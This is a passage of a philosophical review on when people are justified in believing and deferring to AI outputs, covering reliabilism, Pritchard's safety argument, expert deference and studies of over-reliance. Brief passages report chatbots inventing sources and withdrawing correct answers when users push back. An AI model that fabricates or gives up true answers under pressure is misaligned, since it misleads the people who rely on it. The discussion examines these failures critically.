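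There is no formula for choosing how to describe a case, but the patient should look for the narrowest type that she can recognise and that someone has tested. She learns more from a score for medical questions answered using search than from an overall score, provided the developer hasn't replaced the model since the test.

### Missing evidence and the regress

Often she won't find such a score. When people have only a few indicators, those few have too much influence on their judgement, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the "tyranny of the few". Having indicators from independent sources helps, but Durán and Pozzi admit that nobody knows how many are enough.

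Schmidt and Blatt would have independent certifiers judge the evidence, and these certifiers would need to know the developers' main design choices and the problems those developers expect. This would help people who can't judge the evidence themselves, but it gives up some of the theory's original appeal, which was that nobody had to look inside the system. Schmidt and Blatt accept this, citing Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) on the need for some idea of where errors could come from.

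The main rival to computational reliabilism is transparency, the view that people are justified in believing an output when they can see how the system produced it. Since large networks are too complicated to read, researchers often use a simpler program to explain them. Durán and Pozzi ask why anyone should believe that the simpler program describes the network correctly. Another program could check the simpler one, but it would need checking too. The series must end either with a program that people can examine for themselves or with one that people accept on faith. Durán and Pozzi think that reaching a program people can examine would take too many steps to be practical.

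Computational reliabilism has the same problem. Its second step requires reasons for relying on each test, and those reasons depend on other methods that also need support. Durán and Formanek say in a footnote that they don't know where this chain ends. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer their theory to transparency. In practice, a chain of tests can end outside the computer, for example when a pathologist examines tissue from a tumour that the scan system reported. Researchers can also test explanations, by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

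### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys himself came to think reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. Suppose the police use an accurate face-recognition system that identifies an innocent person as a murderer. One mistake hardly changes the system's accuracy, but Humphreys thought an error this serious could be enough for us to stop calling the system reliable.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that people should first find out what kind of error it was. If they run the system again under similar conditions and the error doesn't recur, it was probably bad luck, and they can go on regarding the system as reliable. If it does recur, there are three possibilities:

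- The evidence of reliability may hold only in some conditions. A face-recognition system may work well until people start wearing masks. Users should then suspend their judgement of it for masked faces, without rejecting it altogether.
- The evidence may have been the wrong kind, as with Wu and Zhang's accuracy score. Users should replace it when better evidence becomes available.
- Some evidence may have been missing. NarxCare, which estimates patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán thinks that doctors and researchers have to catch such cases by scrutinising outputs.

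These rules are sensible for investigating an error, but they are less useful for deciding beforehand whether to believe an output. The test for bad luck also works poorly for chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot invents a dangerous dose once in every 50 attempts, a second attempt probably won't repeat the error, even though the fault is a stable feature of the system.

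Schmidt and Blatt's simpler answer is to demand a higher rate of true beliefs when more is at stake. A system can then be reliable enough to sort holiday photos but not to identify murderers. This explains why serious errors matter more, but it still measures reliability by how often the process produces true beliefs.

### Pritchard's parachute

Duncan Pritchard thinks no rate of right answers would be enough by itself. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), he accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but denies that people can gain knowledge simply by trusting it. He considers both the kind of trust we have in people and the kind we have in objects.

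An informant must at least believe what they tell us to deserve the first kind. Pritchard uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. He thinks generative AI fails this condition too. He compares it to a thermometer rather than a liar because, in his view, it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it uses, and so has no beliefs.

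Trust in objects doesn't require belief, but Pritchard argues that it requires safety, meaning the object could not easily have failed. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't *know* it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. They can find out from a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

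The lottery is a better example than the parachute. A 1% chance of death is far too high for a parachute, so people may reject the parachute because of those odds rather than its near misses. Most skydivers would prefer a parachute that nearly failed on every jump but actually failed only once in a million to one that opened smoothly 99% of the time and failed the other 1%. The lottery shows that high odds of being right may not amount to knowledge, but people deciding what to do often care more about the odds.

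Pritchard cites hallucinations, such as references to sources that don't exist, as evidence that generative AI is unsafe. He points out that chatbots usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. A confused expert would have been trying to get the answer right, and a liar would probably keep defending the statement. He concludes that the system has no concern for truth, which Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". It usually gives true answers because it imitates experts, but it can easily give false ones.

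Chatbots still invent things, and under pressure they sometimes also withdraw correct answers. That makes the withdrawals weaker evidence of indifference to truth, but it supports Pritchard's conclusion that the answers could easily have been different. His argument is less convincing when he applies it to generative AI as a whole. A current model will name the capital of France correctly however often people ask, so that answer is safe in his sense, but its account of an obscure court case may not be. Systems that search for sources or run calculations also have ways of catching errors that a model working from memory lacks. The generality problem applies to safety as much as to reliability. Pritchard's conclusion holds for someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells them, because that habit will easily lead to false beliefs.

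Pritchard's premise about understanding has held up less well. He infers from how developers train AI systems, and from the systems' strange mistakes, that they only imitate thought. For example, he says that image systems can fail after tiny changes that people cannot see, but he cites a study from 2019. Current models have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so there was no existing solution to imitate. This doesn't prove that they have beliefs, but "mimicry" is no longer a good reason to deny it. Pritchard also treats AI agents as a future development and doubts that they will be different, although people were already using them widely when his paper appeared.

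### When the source doesn't matter

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with AI's help if they check its outputs. The clearest case is mathematics, where proofs can be written in a programming language called Lean. Lean proofs are precise enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so when it accepts an AI model's proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions even if nobody understands the model.

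A mathematician who believes the theorem because a proof checker accepted it isn't trusting the AI. The model's search for the proof may be essentially opaque, and the proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a false proof could not easily have passed the check. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the author hasn't slipped in an extra assumption. They also rely on the checker's kernel, but it is small enough for experts to examine, so the justification can reasonably end there.

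Few other questions can be checked this way. Lean can't be used to check whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, and checking with a biopsy puts the patient through an invasive procedure. The system would be of little use to a physician who had to confirm every reading with a biopsy.

### Who answers for the result?

Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do either. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that modern research depends on trust, because large teams produce results that no single member could justify. A biologist may have to accept a statistician's analysis without being able to follow it. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of such colleagues "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". He meant moral trust, in which the biologist counts on the statistician not to invent data and can hold her responsible if she does.

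Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI differs from the instruments scientists have long used without understanding them. With those instruments, scientists could trust someone who did understand them and took responsibility for them. No such person exists for an essentially opaque AI system, even among its developers. Scientists depend on the system, which Koskinen calls a "quasi-agent", much as they depend on a colleague, but it can't take responsibility for its results.

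Researchers designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Scientists would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but they might miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists test such systems. But tests measure only a system's reliability, and Hardwig asked whom to hold responsible. Koskinen sees less of a problem when scientists use AI only to suggest hypotheses and then justify them by other means.

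Koskinen may be asking for too much understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and its makers could still be held to account for how they tested and sold it. Similarly, a research team can answer for its choice of an AI system, the tests it ran and the limits it reported. It is harder to see who could answer for judgements that the system learned from data and nobody chose, such as which faint marks on a scan to ignore. A team that doesn't know the system makes such a judgement can't defend it to a colleague.

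## How far should people defer to AI, and what does each kind of mistake cost?

Suppose the physician with the chest-scan system has good evidence that it reads scans better than she does. The system then reports a tumour where she sees only an old scar. Its record gives her a reason to believe the report, but she has to decide whether her own reading should still count.

### Replacing one's own reasons

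The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that when someone is better placed than you to find the truth, their judgement *preempts* your own reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed against them. She was writing about human authorities, and she adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. The main argument for preemption is that if an authority has been right more often than you, letting your own view pull you away from theirs will usually move you away from the truth.

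*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) asks whether the same holds for machines. Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition, under which something is an authority for you if it is much better placed than you to reach the truth about some subject, it is able and prepared to help you reach it, and you recognise this. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify if beliefs and an intention to communicate aren't required. They already do the work of expert advisers, they beat experts at some narrow tasks, and laypeople can't follow their reasoning any better than they can follow a specialist's. Only their performance against experts supports the track-record argument, since a bad system could also give advice whose reasoning nobody can follow.

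Lange then argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI. An authority may have missed something that the layperson knows, and users of a system with an impressive record may assume that its output reflects everything relevant. People who defer to a corrupt community's authorities may lose the means to see that it is corrupt, and AI can also shape what its users read and hear without their noticing. Finally, a doctor who sets aside her own medical reasons and accepts an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasons to replace them. This objection matters less to a reliabilist, who thinks the system's record is reason enough, but the doctor would still struggle to explain the diagnosis to her patient.

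Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the output is one reason among others. In practice, he would have the physician withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, for example if the patient is a child and all the tests used scans of adults.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
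- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as an old X-ray showing the same scar.

Otherwise she defers, so in ordinary cases her own reading of the scan makes no difference. This makes the rule closer to preemption with a list of exceptions than the name "total evidence" suggests.

### Can a weaker opinion make the result worse?

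Suppose that, of 100 scans that either show a tumour or don't, the system judges 80 correctly and the physician 60, and that their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will judge 48 correctly, only the system 32, only the physician 12, and neither 8. The physician will get 80 right if she always follows the system, but only 70 on average if she gives her own view equal weight and tosses a coin when they disagree. Adding a weaker judge's opinion can therefore make the result worse, as the track-record argument implies.

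The trouble comes from giving her opinion too much weight. Correctly weighted, her opinion would never change the verdict in this example, because the system is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements. But it should change how confident she is, because the system is right 86% of the time when she agrees with it (48 out of 56) and only 73% of the time when she disagrees. If she had set her own view aside completely, she wouldn't know which scans needed a second test.

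Her opinion can also improve the verdicts if she knows when to rely on it. Suppose she feels certain about 20 of the scans and is right about 19 of those, but does little better than chance on the rest. If the system is right 80% of the time in both groups, she should overrule it on the 20 and follow it on the other 80, and would get 83 right. However, scans that are easy for her may be easy for the system too. If it is right about all 20, overruling it loses her a correct answer. Lange's fourth condition is a safer guide than a feeling of certainty, because it depends on whether she has information the system lacked.

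### Authority, expert or instrument?

Some philosophers deny that AI can be a full authority on its own. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high accuracy doesn't make a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI lacks. They think a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. AI by itself can have at most weak authority, and only in certain contexts, according to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice.

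AI's recent successes in mathematics make their claim about intellectual abilities harder to defend. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't answer the track-record argument, which requires only that the system be right more often than the user. A lack of understanding matters more when a case is unusual. A radiologist who understands why tumours look as they do may realise that a scan is unlike any she has seen, while a system without that understanding may read it as routine. That is a reason to apply Lange's first condition strictly.

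Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) make a narrower objection in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*. They argue that AI cannot be an authority in medicine as long as medicine looks for causes as well as statistical correlations. Suppose doctors scan the sickest patients first, and a system learns that patients who have urgent scans die more often. Its predictions may be excellent, but cancelling the scans would not save anyone. The objection is strong when a doctor is choosing a treatment, but weaker when she only wants to know whether a tumour is there.

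Philosophers also disagree about comparing AI with human experts. People often argue that laypeople should trust an opaque AI system as they would trust a doctor, because they can't see inside an expert's mind either. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects this argument, denying that experts and AI systems are equivalent "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was never meant to prove that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. They add that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The philosopher of science Duede thinks it is neither, because we believe instruments and experts for different kinds of reasons, and our reasons for believing AI don't reduce to either kind.

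Boisseau is right that opacity alone is no reason to trust anything. Even when people can't follow a doctor's reasoning, they trust the doctor because medical schools examine doctors, colleagues watch them work and regulators can bar them from practising. Whether a hospital's AI system deserves similar deference depends on whether anyone checks it in comparable ways, whatever we call that deference.

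### Losing the ability to check

Even a system that deserves deference may reduce its users' epistemic autonomy, their ability to form, check and revise beliefs by their own judgement. A physician who accepts a system's readings of scans for years gets less practice at reading them herself. As her skill fades, she becomes less likely to notice when the system starts to fail, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner.

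Lange thinks his view reduces this danger, because physicians must stay alert for his four conditions. This seems optimistic. Under his rule, physicians defer in ordinary cases, and watching for exceptions gives them little practice at reading ordinary scans, which they need in order to recognise the exceptions. To keep them in practice, a hospital could have them read a sample of scans before they see the system's answers. Lange gives no measurements of how quickly experts lose their skills, so it's hard to say how large the sample should be.

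Another danger is that many people may depend on the same source. Suppose two doctors each misread 10% of scans, and their mistakes are unrelated. A patient who consults both will get two wrong answers only 1% of the time. If both doctors switch to a system that misreads 5%, each becomes more accurate, but the patient now gets two wrong answers 5% of the time. The doctors will also never disagree, so she has no sign that she should look further. Real doctors tend to struggle with the same difficult scans, which makes the difference smaller. But Lange's third condition, that a comparable authority disagrees, is of little use if every authority consults the same model.

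People also defer to AI on questions where it has no track record. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examines people who treat large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, as authorities on subjective personal questions, and warns that they may let the models form and revise their beliefs for them. In an experiment with 520 participants, people with warmer and more positive views of AI were more likely to use it this way. Nobody can score a chatbot's accuracy on whether to leave a marriage, so the track-record argument doesn't support deferring to it on that question.

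The usual reply is that people already depend on experts for most of what they know, and research would be impossible otherwise, as Hardwig argued. Deference can also serve a person's own aims. A patient who lets a specialist interpret her scan has more time to decide whether to have the operation, which is the decision that belongs to her. People also use their own judgement when they choose whom to believe and when to stop believing them.

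Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar position. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The document compares healthy dependence on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even when we can't easily check what they tell us. It adds that the source must be reliable and that people's trust must respond to how reliable it is. The document describes the company's aims, not how its users behave.

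The second requirement is difficult to meet. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Among people who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record went on to persuade 67% and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The researchers chose questions that people usually find hard, so participants had little chance of spotting the errors themselves, but hard questions are also the ones on which people most need advice.

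### Two aims and two costs

William James pointed out in 1896 that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Someone who believed nothing would never be wrong, but would never learn anything. Similarly, a person who rejects every AI output avoids its errors but misses its correct answers. Whether that is better than accepting the outputs depends on how often the AI is right, and on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

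Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right about 800 of them.

| Policy | Mistakes | Total cost if both kinds of mistake cost 1 | Total cost if a wrong acceptance costs 9 and a wrong refusal costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's answer | 200 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Always refuse it | 800 | 800 | 800 |

If an AI's answer is 80% likely to be right, a person should accept it when wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing are equally harmful. But if wrongly accepting is nine times as harmful, they should refuse, even though they will be wrong four times as often as if they accepted.

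The general rule follows from comparing the expected costs. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, C_o the cost of accepting a wrong output and C_u the cost of refusing a right one. Accepting costs (1 − p) × C_o on average, and refusing costs p × C_u. Accepting is therefore better when (1 − p) × C_o < p × C_u. Adding p × C_o to both sides gives C_o < p × (C_o + C_u), so the person should accept when

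p > C_o / (C_o + C_u).

If following a wrong answer from an AI does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the AI has to be right more than half the time to justify deferring to it. If following a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the AI has to be right more than 90% of the time.

The rule is easy to misapply because p is the chance that the AI is right *when the two disagree*, not its overall accuracy. Suppose they also agreed on 9,000 other questions and were right about 8,900 of them. The AI would then be right 97% of the time overall, above the 90% threshold, but still in only 80% of the disagreements. A user who relied on the published accuracy figure would accept outputs they should refuse.

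The harm from over-trust and under-trust also depends on the AI's advice. If an AI wrongly rates a car's price as reasonable and the buyer believes it, she overpays. She also overpays if it correctly rates the price as too high and she ignores it, so both mistakes do the same damage in this case.

People can often check instead of simply deferring or refusing. In the nine-to-one example, where a wrong refusal costs 1, the better policy costs 800 over 1,000 disagreements, an average of 0.8 each. A check that always settled the question would therefore be worth making every time if it cost less than 0.8.

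The sum leaves out effects that build up over time. Each acceptance may slightly reduce a person's ability to catch the next error, although a physician who ignores the system also misses the chance to learn from tumours that it found and she didn't. The sum also treats mistakes as unconnected. If 200 hospitals give the same wrong dose in the same week, the harm may be much worse than from 200 separate mistakes, because supplies of the antidote could run out. Who is harmed is also left out of the sum. The physician decides whether to accept the reading, but the patient suffers most of the harm if she is wrong.

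### Measuring both mistakes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, and finds no agreement on how to measure this. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions depend only on whether the advice was correct, so they don't show whether the person made a bad decision. Someone who sensibly accepts every answer in the equal-cost example would still count as over-relying 200 times.

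Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings, which the researchers chose so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and accepted wrong advice in 15.3%. They were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time in the four versions of the experiment, so they would have done better by always accepting the advice. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped.

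These people rejected correct advice more times than they accepted wrong advice, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. But they rejected only 28% of the correct advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice, so their rate of over-reliance was higher than their rate of under-reliance. A report that gives only the counts or only the rates can make the same people look too suspicious or too gullible.

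The experiment also tested whether showing more of the AI's reasoning helped. Some people saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the car's specifications, with an explanation for each. Out of every 100 decisions, the fuller display reduced rejections of correct advice from 24.2 to 17.0, but acceptances of wrong advice rose from 14.1 to 16.1. People were mostly agreeing with the AI more often. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the fuller display was better, with 33.1 mistakes per 100 decisions instead of 38.3. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as bad, the fuller display was worse, with a weighted total of 161.9 instead of 151.1. The rise in wrong acceptances was small enough to be chance, so the second comparison is much less certain than the first.

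People can also decline to answer, which avoids error but gains no truth. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was usually wrong, so the study measured only over-reliance. In one of its five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time.

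In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more likely than not to be right. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, people with access to AI were right only 16% of the time but declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without AI.
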